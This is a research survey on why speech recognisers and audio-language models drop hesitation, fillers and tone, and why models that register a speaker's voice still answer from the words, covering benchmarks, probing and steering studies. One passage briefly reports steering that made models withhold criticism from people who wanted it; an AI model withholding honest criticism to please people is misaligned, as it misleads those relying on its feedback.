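Even without retraining, recognisers differ in how closely they keep to a speaker's exact words. *The Role of Disfluencies in Speech Translation* (Züfle, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of two recognisers, Canary and Whisper, with a verbatim and a cleaned transcript of the same telephone conversations. Canary's output was much closer to the verbatim transcript, with an error rate of 16% against 25% for the cleaned one. Whisper's was about equally far from both, at 20% for the verbatim transcript and 22% for the cleaned one.

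Kim's remedy leaves the recogniser unchanged. A set of simple classifiers uses the internal states of the decoder and encoder to predict whether a filled pause belongs in each gap between two output words. This raised the share of filled pauses recovered in the meetings from 6.6% to 74%, and about 93% of those in the output were correct. It added 14% to the processing time and changed none of the words.

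The method could not restore restarts to the transcript. When a speaker breaks off in the middle of a word, Qwen3-ASR is already committed to a complete word by the first token. When a speaker repeats a word, the decoder gives the next word a higher probability than the repetition. The user's answer might therefore be transcribed as "um that could uh work", where the fillers still give the language model some evidence that the user may be unsure.

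### What cleaned transcripts cost

Some of the loss is deliberate, since developers often clean transcripts to make them easier to read. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam, 2026) measures how this cleaning affects a program that labels dialogue acts. A dialogue act is what an utterance does in a conversation, such as asking a question, agreeing or holding the floor.

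The researchers prepared nine versions of each transcript. Besides the original, five versions each made one change: removing fillers and backchannels, removing punctuation, removing "like" and "well", expanding colloquial spellings, or keeping only letters and digits. A lightly cleaned version was in lower case without punctuation, and a heavily cleaned version also removed fillers and expanded colloquial spellings. The last version simulated speech recognition errors. Six classifiers, from a simple word-counting model to the neural network RoBERTa, learned the task on three collections of conversations: Switchboard telephone calls, research meetings and scripted call-centre dialogues. Each classifier was always tested on the same version it had been trained on, so it could adapt to the changes.

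The scores are macro-F1. F1 combines the share of a category's cases that the classifier found with the share of its guesses for that category that were right. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all the categories, counting rare ones as heavily as common ones, and a perfect score is 1. RoBERTa's results, averaged over five training runs, were as follows.

| | Original | No fillers or backchannels | Heavy cleaning |
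|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 0.593 | 0.550 | 0.485 |
| Telephone calls | 0.449 | 0.447 | 0.393 |
| Call centre | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.698 |

Heavy cleaning lowered the score of every neural classifier on every collection in every run. Removing only fillers and backchannels always lowered scores on the meetings and the call-centre conversations, but had mixed effects on the telephone calls. There, BERT, a close relative of RoBERTa, improved from 0.440 to 0.449, while ALBERT, another relative, fell from 0.420 to 0.409.

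Much of the extra damage from heavy cleaning seems to come from removing punctuation. The call-centre transcripts had no punctuation, and heavy cleaning lowered scores there no more than removing the fillers did. The word-counting model's software discarded punctuation before counting, which is the only reason the model appeared not to need it. When Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam corrected this, removing punctuation lowered its score by 0.036 on the telephone calls and 0.078 on the meetings. The transcribers had heard the speakers, so their commas and question marks presumably preserved a little of the prosody.

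The list of fillers was also too broad for a test of hesitation, because it included "mhm" and "uh-huh", which often make up an entire backchannel. Deleting them emptied 43% of the backchannels in the meetings and 38 of the 50 in the call centre, so the classifiers had nothing to label. In a control, Onyekwelu-Udoka and Islam deleted only "um", "uh" and "erm". All six classifiers still did worse on the meetings, by 0.015 to 0.039, but the loss in the call centre almost disappeared. The earlier loss there had come mostly from deleting backchannels, and people following a script may have little reason to hesitate anyway.

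One category in the meetings, the "hold", comes close to the flight example. A hold is a stalling remark before an answer or an agreement. The word-counting model found 31% of holds when the transcript included fillers, but only 10% when the full list of fillers was removed. Annotators probably recognise many holds by the "um" itself, so the drop shows that removing fillers makes stalling harder to detect, but not that anyone could have inferred from the "um" why the speaker stalled.

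Milder cleaning did little harm. When the researchers lowercased the text and expanded colloquial spellings but kept fillers, backchannels and punctuation, scores on the telephone calls and call-centre dialogues stayed within 0.013 of the original. That control used a single training run.

Using a real speech recogniser lowered scores much more than the cleaning did. Classifiers trained on accurate transcripts of the meetings scored between 0.14 and 0.28 lower when they labelled Whisper's transcripts instead. But Whisper's word error rate on those recordings was 41%, and that many ordinary mistakes would disrupt any task.

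### Recovering hesitation from timestamps

*Affective Marker Fusion with ASR-Erased Time for Behavioural Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition* (Kumar, Mishra and Lone, 2026) tries to recover some of the hesitation from gaps in the timestamps. When an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system deletes an "um", the time it took remains as a gap between the end of one stretch of text and the start of the next.

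*Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention* (Gu, Luo and Guo, 2026) uses BAH, a Canadian collection of 1,427 videos that 300 people recorded of themselves answering questions designed to bring out willingness, resistance or mixed feelings. Three behavioural experts marked where each person showed ambivalence or hesitancy. Whisper produced the transcripts, and only 7% of them contain any filler words.

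Kumar and colleagues computed 16 features from the timestamps, including the number and length of the gaps, the rate of speech, and the gap just before a word such as "but". To compare these features with other sources of information, they gave each source to a simple classifier and measured its average precision, which is high when the classifier ranks the ambivalent videos above the rest. Ranking at random would score about 0.61, because 61% of the test videos were ambivalent.

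| Information given to the classifier | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Transcript, encoded by a language model | 0.811 |
| Eleven markers in the transcript, such as hedges and negations | 0.800 |
| Sound, encoded by a model trained on emotional speech | 0.764 |
| Sixteen features from timestamps | 0.718 |
| Twenty-eight measurements of prosody from the sound | 0.666 |

The timestamps did better than conventional measurements of pitch, loudness, pauses and voice quality, even though the classifier using them had no access to the sound. Predictions from the two were only moderately correlated (0.44), so the timestamps were not just a cruder version of the same measurements.

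The name "ASR-erased time" slightly overstates what the features can show. The timestamps are the same whether a gap contains a deleted "um" or silence. Some features, such as speech rate, do not depend on deletions at all. The comparison is good evidence that timing helps identify ambivalence, but weaker evidence that the deleted sounds do.

The timestamp features also added almost nothing to a strong system. Kumar and colleagues combined six classifiers that used text, sound and video, and reached a macro-F1 of 0.731, compared with 0.694 for the best earlier system. Adding the timestamp features as a seventh classifier raised average precision by 0.003 but did not improve macro-F1, so the team left the features out. They had only 124 videos to tune the combination, which may be too few to learn when to give the timestamps more weight than the words.

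Researchers can also measure hesitation from the audio rather than the transcript. Martins, Pisaia and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition*, did this for the same videos because they thought a speech recogniser's filler counts might be unreliable. They divided each answer into five-second windows and computed 74 features, including the delay before speech, the length of pauses, changes in pitch, and hedges in the text. Adding these features and averaging five separately trained models raised average precision from 0.835 to 0.875, but it is unknown how much of the gain came from the averaging.

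Transcripts are so informative in BAH partly because the answers are long, about 130 words on average, which leaves room for expressions like "I guess" and "but". A user who answers a booking assistant in three words uses far fewer such expressions. Timing could be more informative there, but BAH's long answers can't be used to measure how much more.

### Translating hesitant speech

Translation is a useful test of how systems treat disfluency because a translator has to decide what to do with a false start. To build the Uh-Mazing benchmark, Züfle and colleagues had people translate 80 disfluent utterances from Switchboard into eight languages, keeping the disfluencies.

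To compare types of disfluency, researchers inserted each type into a cleaned transcript and had four text models translate the result. They scored the translations with COMET-Kiwi, a program that estimates how well a translation preserves the meaning of the original. Filled pauses and phrases such as "you know" made no measurable difference. False starts and self-repairs lowered the score by 3 to 4 points, whatever else was in the sentence. One likely reason is that an abandoned phrase contains words with meanings of their own, which can mislead a model about what the speaker ended up saying.

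The result does not show that translators can safely drop an "um", because COMET-Kiwi was trained mostly on fluent text and its scores change little when a disfluency disappears but the main content survives. A translation that turns a doubtful "um, yes" into a plain "yes" may score almost as high as one that keeps the hesitation. Human annotators marked the errors of four systems, some of which took in sound directly, and found more disfluencies missing (1,098) than rendered wrongly (446).

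In a separate experiment, 18 people rated the emotions in the same 80 utterances. Some heard the recording, some read a verbatim transcript and others read a cleaned one without disfluencies. Ratings of fear and sadness were higher with the cleaned transcript than with the verbatim one, but the share of negative labels was lower, at 34% compared with 39%. For the recordings it was 30%. Züfle and colleagues conclude that removing disfluencies makes speakers seem more negative, but the differences are small and inconsistent.

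The raters agreed with one another on whether the main feeling was positive, negative or neutral in 67% of cases when they read the cleaned text, and in about 61% when they read the verbatim text or heard the recording. Cleaning had made the speakers' feelings seem clearer. An assistant that receives only cleaned text may likewise not notice that a user's attitude is unclear and that it should ask.

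Translation systems can get better at keeping disfluencies without retraining. Adding two examples of disfluent translations to the prompt raised the score of one open model, Tower, by up to 5 points on a measure of character overlap with human translations, while COMET-Kiwi's estimate of translation quality changed little. Asking for the disfluencies without giving examples was less reliable. It raised the scores of Google's Gemini in every language but lowered Llama's by as much as 17 points in some.

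### From sound to vectors

An audio-language model works from the sound instead of a transcript. In a common design, an encoder turns the sound into a series of vectors, and a smaller component called a projector converts these into the format that the language model expects. The information that the encoder keeps depends on its training. Training it to transcribe rewards it for telling words apart, so a long silence or a falling pitch is useful only as far as it helps with that.

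Training of this kind does not necessarily remove everything else. Kim's classifiers recovered most filled pauses from a recogniser that almost never transcribed them. In experiments by Yadavalli and colleagues, Whisper's encoder was also the best source of information about sarcasm and emotion, but they had retrained it for those tasks, so the original encoder may have kept less.

The processing after the encoder can matter as much as the encoder itself. Kumar and colleagues used HuBERT, an encoder that learns by predicting category labels for hidden stretches of speech. When they averaged its output over a whole video, a simple classifier recognised ambivalence with an average precision of 0.606, no better than chance. When they kept the encoder unchanged but trained a classifier to give some moments more weight than others, average precision was 0.816. A one-second pause in an answer of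 nearly half a minute has little effect on an average, so a system can lose a hesitation that its encoder preserved.

### From vectors to tokens

Some speech models replace each vector with a whole number, called a semantic token. Developers sort the vectors into clusters, perhaps 500 or 2,000 of them, and keep only the cluster number for each vector. Two moments of speech in the same cluster get the same token, even if the speaker's pitch was different.

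Onda, Fukayama and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens*, tested how sensitive such tokens are to prosody. They digitally changed the pitch or loudness of one word in recorded sentences and counted how many of that word's tokens changed. The table shows the results for a 15% rise in pitch, using 2,000 clusters and the final layer of each of four encoders.

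| Encoder | What its training rewards | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|
| ContentVec | Predicting HuBERT's labels whoever is speaking and at whatever pitch | 7.4% |
| data2vec | Predicting detailed vectors for hidden stretches of speech | 11.6% |
| HuBERT | Predicting category labels for hidden stretches of speech | 13.4% |
| emotion2vec | As data2vec, plus capturing the emotion of the whole utterance | 28.5% |

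ContentVec is trained to disregard pitch, and its tokens changed least. Emotion2vec, which was also trained on emotional recordings, produced the most sensitive tokens. The other three encoders responded more to a change in one word than to the same change across the whole sentence. Making an entire sentence louder had almost no effect on their tokens, so a reply that is quiet throughout may produce nearly the same tokens as a confident one.

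A change in the tokens is not necessarily informative. Onda and colleagues did not test whether a model could detect the rise in pitch from the tokens. Emotion2vec's final layer also produced very different tokens when different people read the same sentence, so some of its sensitivity is unrelated to what a speaker is conveying.

The experiment left out duration because developers often delete repeated tokens to shorten the sequence. This may be the most harmful step for hesitation. If a second of silence becomes fifty identical tokens and the software keeps one, the model can no longer distinguish it from a silence of a fifth of a second. A drawn-out "thaaat" shrinks in the same way. The encoder may have represented the delay accurately before the repeated tokens were deleted.

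Acoustic tokens come from a codec, a program trained to compress sound and rebuild it. Its training rewards whatever helps the copy resemble the original, which should include prosody. *Is Prosody Encoded in the Neural Audio Codec Mimi?* (Ballier, Saloev and colleagues, 2026) examines the codec behind the conversational system Moshi. Mimi produces eight tokens for every 80 milliseconds of sound. The first mainly captures speech sounds, and the others add acoustic detail.

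The researchers made 1,029 versions of the sentence "He arrived on time", varying the length, pitch and pitch movement of the last syllable in small steps. They then used a simple classifier to identify these three properties from the tokens. It was correct 92.3% of the time for length, 15.5% for pitch and 8.1% for pitch movement.

The low score for pitch is weaker evidence of failure than it looks. The pitches ran from 100 to 490 hertz in steps of 10, so guessing would succeed about once in 40 attempts, and an answer that missed by a single step counted as wrong. Ballier and colleagues attribute the high score for duration to longer syllables taking up more tokens. Longer silences also take up more tokens. A one-second delay fills about twelve steps of Mimi's output, and a model that receives all of them can in principle count them. The user's trailing pitch may be harder to recover, though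 one artificial sentence is limited evidence for judging a codec.

Developers can also design tokens to carry prosody. *ProsoCodec* (2026) describes a codec for converting one voice into another that receives the words and the speaker's identity as separate inputs. Because its tokens have very little capacity, training favors using them for intonation and rhythm rather than repeating information from those inputs.

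Models that skip tokens and pass continuous vectors to the language model still need a projector, but the projector is probably not the reason such a model would book the night flight despite the user's halting answer. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) used probes to test whether paralinguistic information survives the projector. In Qwen2-Audio, the projector rearranged the vectors so much that a standard measure of similarity between one layer and the next fell from about 0.95 to 0.60. Yet in this model and one other, the probes were still about 78 to 81% accurate at the projector, close to their best result in the encoder. Qwen2-Audio's projector is a single linear step from 1,280 numbers to 4,096, which can rearrange information without discarding it.

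## Why models that register tone still answer from the words

An audio-language model may receive the silence before "That could work..." and the voice trailing off after it, yet still book the night flight as if it had read a transcript. Text dominance is a model's tendency to follow the words when the voice conflicts with them. The model may have missed the tone, or detected it and given it too little weight. Both faults lead to the same answer, so researchers first measured how often models follow the words, then looked inside some of them to learn why. Most of the tests use emotions, because an actor can read one sentence in several moods.

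### Neutral, matching, conflicting and wordless speech

*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions about speakers' emotions, divided into four conditions. In the neutral condition, actors read bland sentences such as "Kids are talking by the door" in angry, sad or cheerful voices. In the matching condition, the words and the voice express the same emotion. The conflicting condition uses sarcastic lines from television shows, and the wordless condition uses sounds such as laughs and sighs. When there were words, the researchers gave the model the transcript, the recording or both.

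They tested six models, one of which could only read text. The table shows the accuracy in each condition of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average score. The last column shows what a program would score on the recordings by always choosing the most common emotion.

| | Transcript | Recording | Both | Most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 97% | 35% | 42% | 17% |
| Matching | 39% | 38% | 40% | 27% |
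| Conflicting | 32% | 37% | 43% | 39% |
| No words | – | 16% | – | 33% |

The 97% was easy to achieve because "neutral" was the right answer for every bland transcript. Given the recordings, Gemini still labelled 43% of the angry ones neutral.

Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on neutral sentences fell from 34% to 20% when it received a transcript along with the recording, even though the recording already contained the same words. It recognised 38% of the angry voices from the recording alone, but only 11% with the transcript added. This is good evidence of text dominance, because the voice was the same each time. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved when it had both, so the effect is not universal.

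In one of the conflicting clips, a character calls a party fantastic and asks to hear more, because "hearing about that never gets old!" The words suggest excitement, but the correct label for the voice is anger. Models tended to answer "ridicule" or "frustration" for clips like this, whatever the label was. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models noticed the sarcasm but could not identify the feeling behind it. The scores are weak evidence even for that, since only Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than always giving the most common answer.

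A model can score low on LISTEN for reasons other than ignoring the voice. No model exceeded 43% even when the words and the voice agreed, and some of the labels are debatable. One laugh is labelled "excitement", so the answer "happiness" counted as wrong. The question about that laugh also asked for "the literal meaning of this statement", although the clip contained no words. Chen and colleagues report no human scores to show how hard the task is.

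### Words in the voice and words in the prompt

Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, ran a similar test on six open models, with the misleading words in the written prompt. For example, a recording of a happy voice might come with the text "The speaker's emotion is angry", followed by a warning that the description and the audio might not match. On average, the models followed the false description 78% of the time, or 86% without the sarcasm items. These averages omit one model, SALMONN, because the researchers scored its answers differently.

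Some of the models accepted false text descriptions of speech even though they could clearly detect the feature described from the audio. DeSTA2.5-Audio identified the speaker's gender correctly in 99% of recordings when it had no description, but accepted a false one about as often. Qwen2-Audio identified 54% of emotions from the audio alone, where chance was 12.5%, and also accepted almost every false description. Phi-4 accepted 93% of the false descriptions of emotion, but its score from the audio alone was near chance, at 13.5%, so it may have relied on the text because it could get little information about emotion from the audio.

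Models followed false descriptions of sarcasm less often, between 21% and 65% of the time. But none of them got more than about 14% of the conflicting items right, so the lower rate doesn't mean that they detected the sarcasm.

Spoken words that don't match the voice can mislead a model about the speaker's emotion, and so can a false description in the prompt. *DEAF* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately and then together. In the first test, models heard sentences whose words suggested one emotion while the voice expressed another. In the second, the words and voice agreed, but the prompt misdescribed the voice. In the third, the words and voice conflicted, and the prompt named the emotion the words suggested. GPT-4o-Audio gave the misleading answer 65% of the time in the first test, 95% in the second and 99.7% in the third. It named the right emotion in at most 3% of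 cases, when guessing among the four emotions would have given 25%.

Even when both sources consist of words, models sometimes follow the written one over the spoken one. *When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (Billa, 2026) describes a test in which the recording and transcript conflicted, so a model might hear a sentence about three cats and read a transcript that said five. The prompt warned that the transcript could be wrong and told the model to answer from what it heard. GPT-4o still followed the transcript in 23% of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 17%. When Billa replaced the recording with an accurate transcript, the models had to choose between two written versions, and they followed the wrong one in only 0.9% and 1.6% of cases respectively.

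This preference weakens when the prompt warns more strongly that the text is unreliable. In English and Japanese, Gemini followed the conflicting transcript 19% of the time with the standard warning and 4% when the prompt said that someone had deliberately corrupted it. Asking Gemini to transcribe the recording before answering raised the rate to 33%. A developer who adds a transcript to help an audio-language model may therefore make it rely less on the sound.

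### When following the words is reasonable

People don't always follow the voice either. Xiong and colleagues tested human listeners on 100 of the clips in which the emotion in the voice conflicted with the words. The listeners chose the intended emotion only 51.7% of the time. On clips where at least three of them agreed, the figure was 69.4%. The voices were synthetic, and some apparently did not convey the emotion clearly.

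If the voice is unclear, the words may be the better guide to how someone feels. Suppose that people who say something happy are happy 90% of the time, and that the other 10% are equally likely to be sad, angry or neutral. Suppose also that a listener identifies the emotion in a voice 52% of the time and chooses each of the three wrong answers 16% of the time. Someone now says something happy in a voice that the listener takes to be sad. The two explanations compare as follows:

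happy but sounds sad: 0.90 × 0.16 = 0.144

sad and sounds sad: 0.033 × 0.52 = 0.017

The speaker is about eight times as likely to be happy as sad. A listener who trusts the words will usually be right in conversations like these, but will always be wrong on a benchmark where the words and the voice conflict in every clip and the correct answer always matches the voice.

The benchmark questions are about how the voice sounds rather than how the speaker feels, so answering from the words is still a mistake there. But a model that has learned from speech in which words and voice normally agree is likely to make that mistake.

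This defence doesn't work for every cue. Human listeners were right about the speaker's gender and age in all 100 clips they judged, and DeSTA2.5-Audio was nearly perfect on gender until it read a false description. When the evidence in the voice is that clear, the words should not override it.

Hesitation is usually less clear than gender, so a good assistant would consider the pause before "That could work..." without treating it as a refusal. A test that only counts how often a model follows the voice over the words cannot measure this judgment, because a model scores higher for trusting the voice even when the vocal evidence is poor.

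Benchmark answers also reveal little about whether a model detected the tone, so researchers need other evidence to find out. A model that ignored the sound completely would always name the emotion in the words, which is correct on every matching clip and wrong on every conflicting one. The verdict on its answer would therefore change from correct to misled by the text. Xiong and colleagues often found changes of this kind when they compared each model's results on matching and conflicting clips, and they think the changes show that the models detected the tone. GPT-4o-Audio's verdict changed on 94% of the emotion clips, although it named the right emotion in only 0.4% of the conflicting ones.

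### Three failures behind one wrong answer

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, looked for that evidence in the internal states of four open models. They distinguish three ways in which a model can go wrong:

- **Not perceived.** The tone is lost before it reaches the language model.
- **Misinterpreted.** The sound gets through, but the language model represents it as the wrong thing, such as a question as a statement.
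- **Represented but underused.** The language model represents the tone correctly, but its answer does not reflect it enough.

Peng and Nuchged used recordings in which the delivery changes but the words stay the same, or nearly the same. For intonation, 72 people from around the United Kingdom read three sentences as statements ("He is on the lilo.") and as questions ("He is on the lilo?"). One of the three pairs also changes a pronoun, from "We live in Ealing" to "You live in Ealing?", which gives a small clue. For emotion, the researchers used two collections, CREMA-D and VESUS, in which actors read the same phrases in happy, sad, angry and neutral voices.

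The researchers first tested whether the audio path, which consists of the encoder and the projector, carries the tone. They trained a simple probe on the internal states at each stage and tested it on speakers who were not in its training data. As a control, they did the same with untrained copies of the encoders, since even random processing preserves some information about a sound.

In the second test, the researchers looked inside the language model by applying its own output step at each layer, as Kim did in the search for lost "um"s. This showed whether the model was leaning towards, say, "question" or "statement". They measured how often it leaned further towards "question" for a real question than for a real statement. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They required at least 0.75 before concluding that a model represented the tone.

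The third test measures how much the recording affects the model's answers by comparing them with its answers to two text versions of the same task. One version contains only the transcript and shows what the model would guess from the words. The other adds a note about the delivery, such as "(asking a question)" or "(with sadness)", and shows how well the model does when it doesn't have to listen. If a model is right 20% of the time with the bare transcript, 80% with the note and 50% with the recording, the recording has provided half the improvement that the note did.

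### Where four models lost the tone

Three of the models, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio, have audio encoders related to Whisper. In these models, the tone reached the language model. The probe distinguished questions from statements with an accuracy of 0.71 to 0.81 at the projector, while the untrained copies scored only slightly above 0.5. Its accuracy at identifying which of four emotions a voice expressed was 0.69 to 0.92.

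Phi-4, which has a different kind of encoder, did as well as the others on intonation (0.79) but not on emotion. On CREMA-D, the probe's accuracy was 0.84 partway through the encoder, 0.76 at its last layer and 0.54 at the projector, slightly worse than the untrained copy. On VESUS, the encoder barely represented emotion at any stage. Phi-4's language model therefore receives little information about emotion, so making it rely more on the audio would be unlikely to help.

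The second test covered eleven combinations of a model and a collection of recordings. The researchers excluded a twelfth, DeSTA2.5-Audio on CREMA-D, because the model had trained on those recordings. In eight of the eleven, the late layers of the language model represented the right category, with results between 0.81 and 1. The exceptions were Phi-4 on both emotion collections and Qwen2.5-Omni on VESUS.

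In seven of those eight cases, the model's answers were still worse than those it could give with a written note. The table shows how much of the possible improvement each model got from the recording, with Peng and Nuchged's diagnosis.

| | Question or statement | Emotion, CREMA-D | Emotion, VESUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 36%, underused | 48%, underused | 24%, partly misinterpreted |
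| Phi-4 | 31%, underused | 23%, not perceived | 16%, not perceived |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 30%, underused | 92%, almost fully used | 43%, underused |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 0%, underused | excluded | 59%, underused |

DeSTA2.5-Audio is the extreme case. It answered "statement" to every recording, even though a simple classifier could perfectly separate its internal states for questions and statements. The model evidently registered the difference, but its bias towards "statement" was too strong for the difference to change its answer.

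The evidence about intonation is weaker for the other three models. Peng and Nuchged estimated how many bits of information about the category a simple classifier could extract from the late layers. For questions and statements, where the maximum is 1 bit, these models yielded only 0.23 to 0.41 bits, and the margin of error for Audio Flamingo 3 included zero. The models may have represented the intonation unclearly, so some caution in their answers would be justified. For emotion, the strongest cases reached about 1.5 to 1.75 bits out of 2.

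The written note is also a demanding standard of comparison because it states the tone outright, while a recording leaves room for doubt. A model that sensibly gave more weight to a plain statement than to a tone of voice would also appear to underuse the recording. Peng and Nuchged acknowledge this. The diagnosis of underuse is most convincing where the internal signal is strong but the answers are poor, as with DeSTA2.5-Audio on questions and Audio Flamingo 3 on VESUS.

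### Pushing the answer towards the tone

Peng and Nuchged then changed the internal states to see whether the answers changed too. They made the changes at the layer where the tone was easiest to read and at the position just before the answer.

In one experiment, researchers calculated the difference between a model's average internal states for angry and neutral recordings. They then added this difference, at various strengths, to the model's internal state for a new recording. They did the same for questions and statements, and for happy and sad voices. In all 18 combinations of model and contrast, adding the difference made the matching answer more likely. On CREMA-D, Qwen2.5-Omni recognised 37% of angry voices without the added difference and 100% when it was added at strength 2.

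The other experiment replaced the model's internal state with one from a recording of the same phrase in the opposite tone. A state from an angry recording made "angry" a more likely answer, and a state from a neutral one made it less likely. This happened in every case tested, so the effect does not depend on using an artificial average. The tone represented in the late layers can influence the answer, although its effect is normally too small.

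This is still far from a repair. The push is the same for every recording, so one strong enough to make the model label more voices as angry will also make it label some neutral voices as angry. The researchers judged the strength of the push by how many recordings in the target category it recovered, which ignores false alarms. By that measure, a model that always answered "angry" would score 100% on angry voices. Kwon's experiment had a similar side effect, when strengthening the pattern for recognition made models withhold criticism from people who wanted it. A booking assistant with the same problem would treat every user as reluctant.

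Even this push did not overcome DeSTA2.5-Audio's bias toward "statement". It made the answer "question" slightly more likely, but at the highest strength tested the model still answered "statement" for every spoken question.

Peng and Nuchged also tried a smaller intervention using a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses an internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Between 33 and 102 features, at most 0.5% of the total, accounted for most of the influence on each answer. Changing just those features moved the answers almost as effectively as the larger intervention in 17 of the 18 cases. On acted emotion, some features in two models followed loudness quite closely, which suggests that they respond to real properties of the sound. The features for questions were only weakly related to rising pitch.

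### How a written claim reaches the answer

Banerjee and colleagues traced the influence of the misleading text in one model, Qwen2-Audio. A probe could identify the speaker's gender with perfect accuracy from layer 13 of the model's encoder onwards, and the information was still present after the projector. But the researchers estimated that the text contributed about 18 times as much to the answer as the audio did.

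Researchers first tried to strengthen the audio with a method called back-patching. They copied the model's later internal states for the sound into an earlier layer and ran the model again from there, giving it a second chance to process the sound. The best version closed only about a tenth of the gap between the false answer and the true one. Amplifying the audio states did not help. Increasing them to five times their normal size cut the model's accuracy on an ordinary version of the task from 100% to 10%.

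Back-patching came from earlier work on recordings and transcripts that contain different words, where it reportedly raised accuracy by 16 percentage points. When Banerjee and colleagues tried to reproduce this on 300 items, it corrected 14 answers and made 12 correct ones wrong. They used different synthetic voices from the earlier work, and the method may be sensitive to such details. Because it failed even on the task it was designed for, its failure with tone doesn't show whether the two kinds of text dominance have the same cause.

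They then tried to weaken the text's influence on the answer. A language model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens as it processes later ones, and researchers can block chosen connections to see which of them matter. Blocking the connection between the answer and the false claim had no effect on multiple-choice questions. The model had already copied the claim into its representations of the question and the options, and the answer drew on those copies.

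Blocking worked better when the model described the speaker in its own words. The researchers prevented each new word from drawing on the claim in the model's middle layers. The share of descriptions that repeated the false claim fell from 100% to 38% for emotion and from 100% to 43% for gender. Half of the emotion descriptions now named the true emotion. Accuracy on items with a true claim did not fall, so the intervention had not simply damaged the model. These results come from a few dozen items.

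Banerjee and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice tests can miss a repair that works in free speech. A more drastic version of the repair, which blocked every position after the claim from drawing on it in any layer, did affect the multiple-choice answers. The model went from naming none of the true emotions to naming 53% of them, but its accuracy on items with a true claim fell from 100% to 37%.

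The method has a more basic limitation with a hesitant user. The researchers could block the false claim without changing the recording because the claim was a separate sentence in the prompt. In "That could work...", the same stretch of sound carries the words and the hesitation, and the assistant needs both. It can't work out what the user might be reluctant about unless it recognizes that the user is talking about the flight. The intervention also blocks true claims as readily as false ones.

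Retraining the language model may be more promising. Billa retrained different parts of the Ultravox model on cases where the speech and the transcript disagreed. Ultravox followed the transcript more often when only the layer that passes sound to the language model was retrained, and less often when the language model's attention layers were retrained. This agrees with Peng and Nuchged's findings, although the speech and transcript in Billa's cases disagreed in words, not tone.

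### Sarcasm, where voice and words can help each other

In the tests so far, the voice indicated the correct answer and the text was a distraction, but a listener often needs both to recognize sarcasm. "Oh, that's just great" is sarcastic only if the situation is bad, and the words are part of the evidence for that. A flat or exaggerated voice then confirms that the speaker is being sarcastic.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how well Qwen2.5-Omni could tell sarcastic from sincere remarks without special training. The English remarks came from television comedies and the Chinese ones from stand-up routines. The table shows macro-F1 scores out of 100; guessing would score about 50.

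| | Transcript | Recording | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.9 | 58.6 | 61.8 |
| Chinese | 58.4 | 56.3 | 54.8 |

In English, the model did better with the transcript and recording together than with either one alone. Adding the recording to the transcript corrected 23 cases of missed sarcasm and one false alarm, but introduced 11 false alarms and two misses, for a net gain of 11 correct answers out of 181. This gain is hard to explain if the model simply makes no use of the voice.

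In Chinese, adding the recording corrected 34 missed cases but introduced 43 false alarms, so the model did slightly worse overall. It was using the voice but labeled sincere speech as sarcastic too often. Li and colleagues point to research showing that such models rely on a stereotype of expressive speech, with raised pitch and irregular pauses, that doesn't match how people sound when sarcastic. Stand-up comedians are expressive even when sincere. A model with this stereotype could also mistake a hesitant user for a sarcastic one.

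Training on examples raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score with text, sound and video from 62.2 to 70.1 in English and from 56.3 to 80.3 in Chinese. The Chinese collection had more than twice as many training examples, which may be one reason for the larger gain. Comedians may also have habits that a model can learn without learning how sarcasm works elsewhere.

These results suggest that text dominance may not be a fixed property of audio-language models. The same model became much worse at recognising emotion in LISTEN's neutral sentences when it received a transcript, but better at recognising English sarcasm when it had both audio and transcript. The words of a neutral sentence seem to suggest a definite answer, "neutral", whereas the words of a sarcastic remark often don't show whether it is sarcastic, so the voice can affect the answer more.

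### What tests of the leading closed models add

Researchers need access to a model's internal states to probe or change them, so most of this evidence comes from small open models. The four that Peng and Nuchged examined have between 5.6 and 8.7 billion parameters, and the circuit findings come from one model with about 7 billion. Outsiders can test the leading closed systems only through their answers and actions.

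Older closed models did poorly. GPT-4o-Audio did so in *DEAF*, and *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o was right only 50.3% of the time, no better than chance, when comparing two responses using evidence from the speaker's voice. Newer models do not always do better when the words and the voice conflict. Xiong and colleagues found that, on conflicting emotions, Gemini 3 Flash was right in 2.7% of cases and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash in 6.1%.

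Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial voice systems: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. They synthesised the same words in two deliveries, such as calm and crying, and asked each system 20 times whether the speaker sounded distressed, then did the same for fear and sarcasm. GPT Realtime 2, Gemini and the larger Qwen model reliably recognised the crying, frightened and sarcastic voices, and applied those labels less often to the calm or sincere ones. The larger Qwen model made no mistakes. A text model given only the words never answered that the speaker was distressed or frightened.

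These three systems could therefore detect the tone, although in simulated calls they nearly always acted on the words. That resembles the third of Peng and Nuchged's failures, but asking a system directly about distress may lead it to detect distress it would otherwise have missed. Peng and Nuchged avoided this problem by reading the internal state and the answer in response to the same question.

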